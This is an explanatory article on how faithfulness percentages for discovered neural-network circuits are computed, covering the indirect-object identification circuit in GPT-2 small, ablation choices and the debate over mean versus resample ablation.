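# Faithfulness Percentages for Discovered Circuits in Neural Networks

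## What a circuit is and what the percentage measures

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal computation. Much of the work on language models looks for the small part of the network, called a circuit, that is responsible for one narrow behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. To test a circuit, researchers usually disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the full model's performance on the task remains. Many papers report this faithfulness score as a percentage. A circuit that scores 80 per cent keeps four fifths of the full model's performance on a chosen measure, where a chosen baseline counts as zero.

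AI researchers also use "faithfulness" to describe a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), which is faithful if the steps it gives are the ones that led to the answer. A circuit's faithfulness score compares two runs of the same network, one intact and one mostly disabled. It doesn't measure whether written reasoning is faithful, and researchers can compute it for models that never write any.

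### The model as a running sum and as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have long favoured, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as one unit, usually an attention head or an MLP layer, and sometimes a single neuron.

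Components pass information to one another through a running sum that the model keeps at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and every head and MLP layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it predicts next.

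Because the stream is a sum, one can split it back into its terms. A head in the tenth layer reads the token's vector plus the output of each head and MLP layer in the nine layers below, and each of those terms is a separate route from one component to another. The model can therefore also be described as a graph. The nodes are the components, together with the input and the final output, and an edge is the connection by which one node's output reaches another. Every node has edges to everything downstream of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 small at 32,491. The number is large for a model with 144 heads and 12 MLP layers partly because each head has three separate inputs, and the edges to each input are counted separately. Larger models have far bigger graphs. For the models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in *GKnow* (2026),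 a circuit of 10,000 edges is still under 1 per cent of the total.

A circuit is a subset of a model's nodes or edges thought to be responsible for the model's behaviour on a task. Everything else is the circuit's complement. The most studied example, from Wang, Variengien and colleagues in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. A circuit of nodes keeps each node's output for every component that receives it, while a circuit of edges can keep the output for one component and remove it for another.

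### Logits and the logit difference

The scores at the end of a run are logits, raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities by exponentiating each one and scaling the results to add up to 1. In Wang and colleagues' task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Suppose it gives "Mary" a logit of 16.0 and "John" a logit of 12.5. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Here it is 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.5). If a researcher disables part of the model and the logits become 14.0 and 13.0, the difference falls to 1.0 and "Mary" is less than three times as probable. At zero the two names are equally probable, and below zero "John" is more probable.

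Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. But the right name's average probability was only 49 per cent, so about half of the probability went to words that the logit difference does not include. The metric compares only the two names' logits, so any change that raises or lowers both by the same amount cancels out.

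### Why researchers disable everything outside the circuit

A component's activation is its output on a particular run. Ablating a component means replacing its activation during the run with something that carries no information about the current input (zeros, an average over many prompts, or the value from a different prompt) and letting the rest of the model compute as usual.

Ablating a circuit's complement, which is everything in the model outside the circuit, is a stricter test than ablating the circuit itself. If performance falls when the circuit is ablated, that shows only that the model needed something in it. Ablating the whole first layer would also wreck performance, but the first layer doesn't explain how the model picks names. When the complement is ablated, the circuit has to produce the answer without help. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller,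 Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that information from the real prompt can then reach the output only through the circuit. If performance holds up, the circuit is enough for the task under those conditions. Whether the intact model relies on the circuit is a separate question, since, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out, components elsewhere may compensate when the circuit is gone.

Hanna and colleagues explain the procedure for a circuit of edges, using verb agreement as an example. The phrase "The keys on the cabinet" takes the verb "are", and the corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", takes "is".

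1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it again on the clean prompt, but build each component's input term by term. For an edge inside the circuit, add the sender's output from the current run. For an edge outside, add the saved output from the corrupted run.
3. Read the metric off the final logits.

Running a circuit that contains every edge in the model is the same as running the model on the clean prompt, and running a circuit with no edges is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt.

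In the second step, the components inside the circuit read partly corrupted inputs, so the outputs they send along the circuit's edges are not the ones the intact model would have produced. The test therefore runs the circuit under conditions that never occur in normal use. A central complaint in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) is that a circuit may score well because its computation happens to be compatible with the replacement signals, rather than because it captures what the model ordinarily does.

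### The formula

The raw result of such a test is a number like "a mean logit difference of 2.7", which means little until one knows what the full model gets and what the model gets with nothing left intact. The usual formula puts the result on a scale between those two points:

**score = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))**

Here m is the metric, most often the logit difference, averaged over a set of prompts. The full model has nothing ablated. m(circuit) is measured with every component outside the circuit ablated, and m(empty circuit) with all components ablated. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used the formula in this form, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted it. It remains in use, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026),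 where the components are single neurons.

Suppose the full model has a mean logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit 0.3 and the circuit under test 2.7. The circuit recovers 2.7 − 0.3 = 2.4 out of a possible 3.5 − 0.3 = 3.2, so its score is 75 per cent. The empty circuit's value is subtracted because a fully ablated model can still produce some of the logit difference. Marks and colleagues, who replaced activations with averages, describe the empty circuit as the model's "prior" performance, meaning its performance with information about the task in general but none about the particular input.

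The score can fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent. In the example above, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.9 would score 112.5 per cent, and one with 0.1 would score about −6 per cent. Scores often exceed 100 because some of the model's components make the right answer less likely (Wang and colleagues found several such heads). If these components fall outside the circuit, ablating them lifts the result above the full model's. Extreme values also occur when the full model does barely better than the empty circuit, since the formula then divides by a small number. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 125 of 817 scores fell outside the normal range, the lowest at −0.85 and the highest at 2.49.

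Whether a score of 112 per cent is better than 100 depends on what the score is for, and Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for two aims. Researchers looking for the components that help a model do a task can count a score above 100 as a success. But if they want to describe what the model does, including the parts that hinder it on the task, they should count 112 as an error of 12 points.

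The formula does not specify what replaces the ablated activations, which metric to use for m, what counts as 0 per cent, which prompts go into the averages, or how large the circuit may be, and each choice can change the result. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same 26 heads from Wang and colleagues with three kinds of replacement activation, recomputing the empty circuit each time, and got 0.956, 0.644 and 0.906.

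### Why the number matters

Hanna and colleagues write that faithfulness is what justifies studying a circuit instead of the full model. If the circuit does not behave like the model, conclusions about the circuit may mislead. In practice, researchers use the score as a pass mark. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85 per cent of performance, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses the same threshold, and *GKnow* uses 80 per cent. The score also affects which circuits people find, because many circuit-finding algorithms optimise it or something close to it.

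The main reason to care what the percentage measures is that people often read it as the fraction of a behaviour that someone has understood. Wording in the literature encourages this reading. Marks and colleagues say their formula captures the proportion of the model's performance that the circuit "explains", and *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines faithfulness as the proportion of task performance "explained by the circuit". A reader who sees a score of 85 per cent described this way could easily conclude that we understand 85 per cent of how the model does the task.

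A high faithfulness score does not show that anyone understands the circuit. The full model, treated as a circuit, scores exactly 100 per cent, but identifying it explains nothing about how the model works. A circuit with a low score can also provide a good deal of insight. Marks and colleagues describe an 86-node circuit for verb agreement in a small model, Pythia-70M, that scored 0.21. They still read a fairly clear algorithm off it, in which one pathway detects whether the subject is singular or plural and another carries this information past an intervening clause.

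Researchers discussed the gap between performance and understanding in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023. One participant, whose preferred measure was the "proportion of what's going on that you've explained", guessed that a popular account of certain attention heads (that they continue sequences seen earlier in the text) might be less than 1 per cent of an explanation. Another found that absurdly low and asked what would happen if one replaced the heads with a short program that did only this. The first speaker guessed that the program might recover 10 to 20 per cent of the heads' contribution to the model's predictions, but still thought that most of what was going on remained unexplained. These were rough guesses, but the first speaker was plainly measuring understanding while the second was asking about performance.

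Matching outputs is also weak evidence of a matching algorithm. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit could match the model on a single prompt while computing a very different function. Averaging over many prompts helps, but the average can hide systematic failures if they are rare. Zhang and colleagues looked at the prompts on which GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. With activations outside the circuit replaced by averages, Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model gets right. It made the same mistake as the model on only 15.2 per cent of the prompts the model gets wrong. In one of their test sets, the model erred on just 225 of 26,000 prompts, so the circuit's behaviour on those prompts would barely affect the mean logit difference.

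## How the 87 per cent figure for indirect-object identification was obtained

The standard example of a faithfulness score is the 87 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported for their indirect-object identification circuit, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers still test new methods on this task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, calls it the most replicated task in the field. The paper treats the published heads as the correct answer and checks how many of them six discovery algorithms find. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses the task to compare a new discovery method with older ones. The 87 per cent figure depends on several decisions, most of which could reasonably have been different.

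### The task and its two sets of prompts

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. The model has to complete the sentence with the indirect object, so the task is called indirect-object identification, or IOI. The model can succeed without understanding grammar, because the answer is always the name that has appeared only once.

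Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates. Most describe one person giving another an object, but a few end differently, such as "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to". They filled the templates at random from 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. Each of these names and words is a single token, so each token position has the same role in every sentence from one template. The names come in both orders ("Mary and John", "John and Mary"), so a model that always chose the first name would fail half the time.

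A second set of prompts uses the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so these prompts have no single right answer, but the grammar is unchanged. They form the reference distribution, which supplies the activations that replace the ablated ones.

The two-name prompts make a poor reference distribution because a name appears twice in every one of them. An average over them therefore still contains the information that a name was repeated, which is half the solution. The team used such averages at first, and ablating the heads that detect the repeated name made little difference because the averages supplied what those heads would have contributed.

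### The algorithm and the heads that carry it out

The proposed circuit implements three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

A head reads information from the positions it attends to and writes its result at the position where it is acting. The table lists the circuit's seven classes of heads, using the example sentence.

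| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Send a similar signal, using the record left by the previous-token heads |
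| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last word | Pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The last word | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Path patching, their method, replaces a head's output with its value on a three-name prompt, but only along a chosen route. They patched the direct route from each head to the logits and found three heads that strongly raise the logit difference (the name movers) and two that lower it (the negative name movers). They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, found the four S-inhibition heads, and repeated the process from there.

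The team also tested what the heads do. When they simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. The S-inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and the position matters more. When the team reversed the position signal and left the name signal alone, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so on average the wrong name had the higher logit. There is less evidence for the duplicate-token and induction heads, for which the team omitted some checks for lack of time.

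The circuit's 26 heads are 18 per cent of the model's 144. The paper gives the circuit's size as 1.1 per cent because it counts pairs of a head and a token position. A sentence has about 16 positions, which makes roughly 2,300 pairs, and each head belongs to the circuit at only one position. In an abstract for an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues gave the number of heads as 28.

### The calculation

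The procedure comes down to four steps.

1. Run the model on the three-name prompts. For each template, average each head's output at each position.
2. Run the intact model on the two-name prompts and average the logit difference. The result is 3.56.
3. Run the two-name prompts again, but overwrite each head's output with the average from step 1 at every position where that head is outside the circuit. Let everything else compute as usual, and average the logit difference again.
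4. Compare the two averages. The circuit falls short by 0.46, so its own average is 3.10.

**3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87**

The right name goes from about 35 times as probable as the wrong one to about 22 times.

Wang and colleagues do not subtract the empty circuit's score, so 0 per cent means that the right and wrong names score equally on average. Subtracting it should hardly matter in this design. Only attention heads move information between positions, so with every head ablated the last position receives no information about which names are in the sentence. The model may still score some names higher than others, but the right and wrong names are drawn at random from the same list, so these differences should average out to roughly zero.

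An appendix to the paper gives a second value for the same circuit. It lists the circuit's logit difference before and after removing particular heads. Before any heads are removed, the difference is 2.62, which would be 74 per cent of the full model's 3.56. The paper does not explain why this is lower than the 3.10 used for the 87 per cent figure. Removing the two negative name movers raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, or 114 per cent of the full model's.

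### The choices behind the number

The team first tried replacing activations with zeros, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's typical output. They then used mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average over the reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across the prompts and keeps whatever they share. All the prompts lead up to a name, and those from the same template have the same grammar. The ablated heads therefore still supply the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism for outputting a name at all.

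Averaging separately for each template avoids mixing parts of speech, since the tenth token may be a name in one template and a verb in another. But it means each average uses few prompts, around seven according to Miller and colleagues. They found that the circuit's score rises steadily as the reference set grows.

The circuit's definition includes each head only at certain token positions, and the test keeps the head's output only at those positions. For example, a name mover runs normally at the last token, but the test replaces its output with an average everywhere else. This removes more of the model than a test that leaves the 26 heads running at every position.

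The 87 per cent score is evidence that the circuit's heads are enough, given the rest of the set-up, but it doesn't test the connections between them. Wang and colleagues describe specific links, in which duplicate-token and induction heads feed into the S-inhibition heads, which in turn influence the name movers. But they ablated nodes, and a node that stays in the circuit sends its output to everything downstream. Variengien, one of the paper's authors, later noted that the name movers can therefore receive the induction heads' correct output directly, and gave this as one reason why the circuit does worse under causal scrubbing.

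The 26 heads reach 87 per cent with all 12 MLP layers running normally throughout. Those layers hold about two thirds of the model's weights outside the embeddings, but the 1.1 per cent figure for the circuit's size doesn't count them. The team concentrated on heads because the task depends on moving information between positions, and the paper leaves the role of the MLP layers for future work. Ablating any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all of them except the first took the logit difference to −1.1, so the model can't do the task without them.

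The 87 per cent figure is the circuit's average logit difference across prompts divided by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5.0 and 1.0, and the circuit's are 4.0 and 2.0. Both average 3.0, so the circuit scores 100 per cent, although it matches the model on neither prompt. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 140 per cent, the mean of 80 and 200. Miller and colleagues found that this method also gives substantially higher percentages for the real circuit.

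### Other early circuits

In 2023 researchers published several more circuits with headline figures. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied the same model on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. They measured the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. The full model averages 81.7 per cent and the circuit 72.7 per cent. The paper gives the ratio as 89.5 per cent, though dividing 72.7 by 81.7 gives 89.0 per cent.

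The greater-than circuit consists of four MLP layers and seven attention heads. Its test replaces inputs from MLP layers outside the circuit with those from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 1732 will then favour any year after 1701, which pushes the model towards wrong answers. The replacements in the IOI test favour neither name. The greater-than test is more lenient in another respect, because it leaves everything that feeds into the seven heads intact.

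Hanna and colleagues also traced a fuller circuit back to the input tokens and reported a score of 98.3 per cent for it, relative to their first circuit. The fuller circuit's probability difference was 71.5 per cent, which is 87.5 per cent of the full model's.

A circuit for Python docstrings comes from a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. The model reads a function's definition and part of its documentation, then predicts which argument name comes next. Miller and colleagues, who re-tested the circuit, describe the original test as resample ablation of every node outside it, regardless of token position. The test measured how often the model ranked the right name first. With the circuit's eight heads, it did so on 42 per cent of prompts, against 56 per cent for the full model and 17 per cent for guessing. One could report this as 75 per cent of the full model's performance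 (42/56) or, after subtracting the guessing rate from both, 64 per cent (25/39). Adding three more heads raised the success rate to 58 per cent, slightly above the full model's.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model put more than half of its probability on the correct sport, so the full model scores 100 per cent by construction. Then they simplified the model in stages and recorded the accuracy:

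- Replacing the later layers with a linear classifier, which they built from the model's own weights, left 98 per cent.
- Mean-ablating the attention heads from layer 2 onwards as well left up to 94 per cent, or 85 per cent when the classifier read the sport off straight after layer 6.
- Mean-ablating MLP layer 1 too lowered the 85 to 81.

The team chose accuracy over a score based on prediction error because they expected the later heads mostly to amplify an answer the model already had. Amplification reduces the error without changing which sport the model ranks first. Google DeepMind highlights a figure of 86 per cent, for a version built around five MLP layers and applied only to athletes with two-token names. Guessing among three sports would get about 33 per cent.

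| Task and model | Parts replaced | Replacement | Measure | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | All heads except at 26 head-position pairs; no MLPs | Average over three-name prompts from the same template | Mean logit difference | 3.56 | 3.10 (87% of full model) |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Routes outside the circuit, including those from MLPs | Value on the same sentence with a start year ending in 01 | Probability of valid years minus that of invalid years | 81.7% | 72.7% (published as 89.5% of full model) |
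| Python docstrings, 4-layer attention-only model | All heads except 8, at every position | Value on another prompt | How often the right argument name ranks first | 56% | 42% |
| Sports facts, Pythia 2.8B | Attention from layer 2 on, MLP layer 1, and all later layers | Averages, and a linear classifier for the later layers | Accuracy over three sports | 100%, by selection | 86% |

The 87 and 89.5 per cent figures both describe GPT-2 small, but they can't show which circuit is more faithful because the two tests use different replacements, treat MLP layers differently and measure faithfulness on different scales. Miller and colleagues compared the ablation procedures of seven early works, including these four. No two procedures matched on all six points compared: the size of the parts, whether the researchers intervened on nodes or paths, the replacement values, the token positions, whether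 the test removed information from a normal run or restored it to a corrupted one, and whether it intervened on the circuit or its complement.

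## Choosing what replaces the removed parts

An ablation test blocks some of the information inside a model and lets the rest through. The blocked information depends on how finely the researcher divides the model, where in the graph they replace values, what replacement values they use, which token positions they change, and which parts of the model they leave alone. Each choice changes how much of the task the circuit has to perform by itself.

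### The size of the parts

Researchers have built circuits from whole layers, from attention heads and MLP layers, from single neurons, and from "sparse features", which are patterns of activation that a separately trained network picks out. A test can only keep or remove whole units. If an attention head belongs to the circuit, the test keeps everything the head computes, including computation unrelated to the task. Treating an MLP layer of GPT-2 small as one unit means keeping or removing all 3,072 of its neurons together.

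Circuits are usually built from attention heads and MLP layers, partly because there are few enough of them to test one by one and describe in words. Smaller units let a test remove more of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses single neurons, so a circuit can include a few neurons from one layer while averages replace the rest. A score of 85 per cent is a stronger result for such a circuit than for one made of the whole layers containing those neurons, because much less of the model is still running.

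### Nodes, edges or paths

Suppose head A sends its output to heads B and C, which both send theirs to D. Ablating node A changes what B and C receive. Ablating the edge from A to B changes only B's input, but B's altered output goes to every component that reads from B. Ablating the path from A through B to D sends B's altered output only to D, while any other component that reads from B gets the normal output.

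Ablating nodes is simplest and takes the least compute but, as with the IOI circuit, it doesn't test the connections between them. Edge ablation cuts the connections the circuit leaves out, so it can test a claim about which component feeds which. Path ablation can test a claim about a whole chain of components, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 small, a signal can pass through or skip each of the 24 attention and MLP layers, which gives 2²⁴ (about 17 million) paths even when all the heads in a layer count as one.

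Whether a circuit appears to work at all can depend on whether the test removes nodes or edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits in several models by setting everything outside them to zero. In models with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing components at the source left accuracy at 35 to 90 per cent, while zeroing individual edges left it at 0.5 per cent or less.

### The replacement value

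Suppose a neuron's activation is 7 on the current prompt and 2, 3 and 10 on three reference prompts. Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with 5, the average of the three reference values, and resample ablation replaces it with one of those values. Adding noise might turn it into 5.8 or 9.1. A researcher can also search for the constant, perhaps 4.2, that does the least damage to the model's output.

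| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component sends | Nothing from the component, though later parts may react oddly to a zero | The circuit has to supply general context as well as the answer |
| Added noise | Some of the signal, depending on the amount of noise | Traces of the original, plus a random disturbance | It needs no second prompt |
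| Mean | Whatever varies across the reference prompts | Whatever those prompts share | It isolates the part of the computation specific to the task |
| Resample | The details of the current prompt | What the prompts share, plus details of a different prompt | The model really does produce this activation on some input |
| Optimal constant | Everything specific to the current prompt | A fixed value fitted to the task | It limits the damage that a misleading replacement can do |

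Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero. If a head's output always includes some fixed amount that later layers rely on, zeroing the head removes that amount too, so the resulting drop in performance is weak evidence of whether the head responds to the input. The paper used zero ablation for its main experiments and repeated them with averages in place of zeros as a check.

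To introduce noise, researchers usually add random numbers to the vectors for certain input tokens, such as the name of a landmark, and let the disturbance spread through the model. In one of its checks, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead replaces a head's activation with a random one drawn using the head's usual mean and spread. The new value contains no information about the current input, whereas an activation with added noise still contains the original signal.

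Resampled values, like the averages in the IOI test, keep whatever the reference prompts have in common. This suits researchers studying a narrow task. If every prompt is Python code, for example, the circuit doesn't need to include the parts of the model that recognise Python.

### Token positions, and destroying or restoring the signal

The IOI test kept each head only at certain token positions, which checks a more exact claim. Other tests treat every position alike, which is simpler and works for varied text, where positions have no fixed role.

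Most tests start with the clean prompt and destroy the signal outside the circuit, but others start with the corrupted prompt and restore the clean activations inside the circuit. Both count as successful if the output is close to the full model's. The restoring test is more lenient because, as Miller and colleagues note, it lets information from the clean prompt flow along edges outside the circuit. If a circuit consists of one early head, for example, restoring that head's clean output lets every later component receive it. Those components run as usual and may compute the right answer from it, although none of them belongs to the circuit. Restoring is therefore useful for finding where important information sits, but it is weak evidence that a circuit can do the task alone.

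A researcher can test whether the model depends on the circuit by ablating the circuit, or by restoring everything except the circuit in a corrupted run. If the model does depend on the circuit, restoring the rest should not improve performance in the corrupted run.

### How far the choices move a score

Miller and colleagues varied several of these choices on the IOI circuit. The published 87 per cent came from ablating nodes at specified positions, replacing their activations with averages. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. With averages and specified positions, the median was close to 150 per cent, meaning that the circuit separated the two names about 1.5 times as strongly as the full model did. A score that far above 100 is a poor match to the full model, even though this version of the test is closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, which has particular connections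 and positions.

Edge ablation removes more of the model than node ablation does. Its score may be higher because some of the extra connections it removes push the model towards the wrong name, as they would if they fed the heads that lower the right name's logit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used zero as the replacement and found that cutting edges lowered the score, so there is no general rule for which way the score will move.

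Resampling gave systematically lower scores than averaging on the IOI circuit. The difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. Ablating at every position, instead of following the positions in the circuit's definition, also consistently lowered the scores.

The docstring circuit's scores, by contrast, fell when Miller and colleagues followed the specified positions, which suggests that its heads also matter at positions the definition leaves out. When they ablated edges, replacing activations with averages gave much better results than resampling them. The original researchers had resampled nodes. They might have trusted the circuit much less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had used averages for edges.

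The largest effect was in the sports circuit in Pythia 2.8B. When averages replaced everything in the model, it named the right sport about 33 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among three. When activations from a paired prompt replaced everything, accuracy fell to 0 per cent, because the paired prompt always featured an athlete from a different sport and so supplied evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0 per cent under this resampling. Miller and colleagues don't count this against the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found a full circuit.

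Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by replacing removed edges with their values on a corrupted prompt. With averages as the replacement instead, some docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that still scored well after the change were generally those that kept most of the model's edges. This is probably because a small circuit takes nearly all its input from replacement values, so its score depends heavily on which values are used.

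Changing the replacement can also make a finding disappear. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits on the band of inputs used to extract them and on other bands. Under resampling, circuits did slightly better on their own band, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. Under mean ablation the difference wasn't significant in any model, and under zero ablation it vanished. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and that the circuits had not specialised.

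### A model whose correct circuit depends on the test

Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained language model, so it is hard to say which replacement gives the right answer. Miller and colleagues therefore used a tiny transformer whose algorithm is fully known, because the compiler Tracr wrote a short program directly into its weights. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

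Only two components take part in the computation. An early MLP layer marks which characters are x, and a later attention head averages the marks up to the current position. A direct edge from the input to the head carries both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions, to select which characters to average over.

Does the edge from the input to the head belong to the circuit?

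- **Zero ablation:** the head loses the position information and can no longer compute the proportion. The edge belongs to the circuit.
- **Resample ablation:** the replacement comes from a different string, such as z, w, w, y, x. The characters change, but the third position is still the third position, so the head receives everything it was using. The output stays the same, and the edge doesn't belong to the circuit.

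Both answers are correct, because a circuit has to work out positions itself under zero ablation, while resampling supplies that information. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine a best circuit unless the ablation and the metric are also specified. Their advice on when to use zero ablation for IOI is based on the same point.

The toy model had already misled researchers. An earlier study had used it to grade three circuit discovery algorithms and counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, as zero ablation implies. The algorithms relied on resampling or an approximation of it, so they wouldn't be expected to find an edge that resampling doesn't affect. Miller and colleagues changed the correct circuit to the one that resampling implies and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

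They recommend matching the ablation to how the circuit is defined. This means ablating edges to test a circuit of edges, and using an ablation that distinguishes positions to test a circuit defined at certain positions. For most other choices, they see no single correct method and ask researchers to state exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform.

### The dispute over averages

The choice between averages and samples has been the most disputed. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised three objections to averages in 2022, when they introduced causal scrubbing, a strict test based on resampling.

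One problem with using an average as the replacement is that the model may never produce that activation. Suppose a head outputs +1 when the answer is the first name in the sentence and −1 when it is the second. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 0, which the head never outputs in normal use, so later layers haven't been trained to respond to it sensibly.

The model's response to such a value is unconstrained, so it can also distort the measured performance in either direction. Redwood's researchers imagine a model that predicts a quantity and happens to give larger answers when some unimportant component is set to its mean. Ablating that component will seem to hurt performance on inputs where the model already guesses too high and to help on inputs where it guesses too low.

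Their remaining objection is that averages hide variation the model has to handle. In their example, a model normally relies on components M1 and M2. It was trained with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, so it has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. If M2's average output is zero, replacing M2 with its average has the same effect as switching it off. M3 takes over, performance barely changes, and the researcher concludes that M2 doesn't matter. Replacing M2 with its value on a random input gives the rest of the model a wrong signal instead of zero, and performance falls.

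Support for using averages as replacements comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which relied on them to find and test some of the most fully described circuits in any language model.

#### The weight-sparse study

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which should make the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

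They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a chosen prediction error, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86 per cent on the right answer. The nodes were very small units, such as single neurons and single channels of an attention head. The algorithm froze every node outside this set, at every token position, at its average over the whole training distribution.

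The study therefore reports the size of a circuit that reaches a set level of performance, whereas a faithfulness score usually measures the performance of a circuit of a set size. At the same prediction error, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models of similar overall ability. After choosing the nodes, the team also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits to correct its confidence, and they say it is unclear whether this is legitimate in general.

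The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark comes next.

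Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because extra tokens dilute the average. The full model did fail on them, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They also made the model close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment above it. These successful predictions are better evidence that they understood the mechanism than the circuit's prediction error is. However, they simplified this circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate.

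Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable systems.

#### OpenAI's reply

In response to Redwood's objections, Gao and colleagues argue that unusual activations outside the circuit matter only if the circuit depends on them, and that the effect should then be harmful much more often than helpful. Using averages would therefore tend to make a circuit look worse than it is, which is the safer error. To guard against hidden variation, they also ablated each circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance collapsed.

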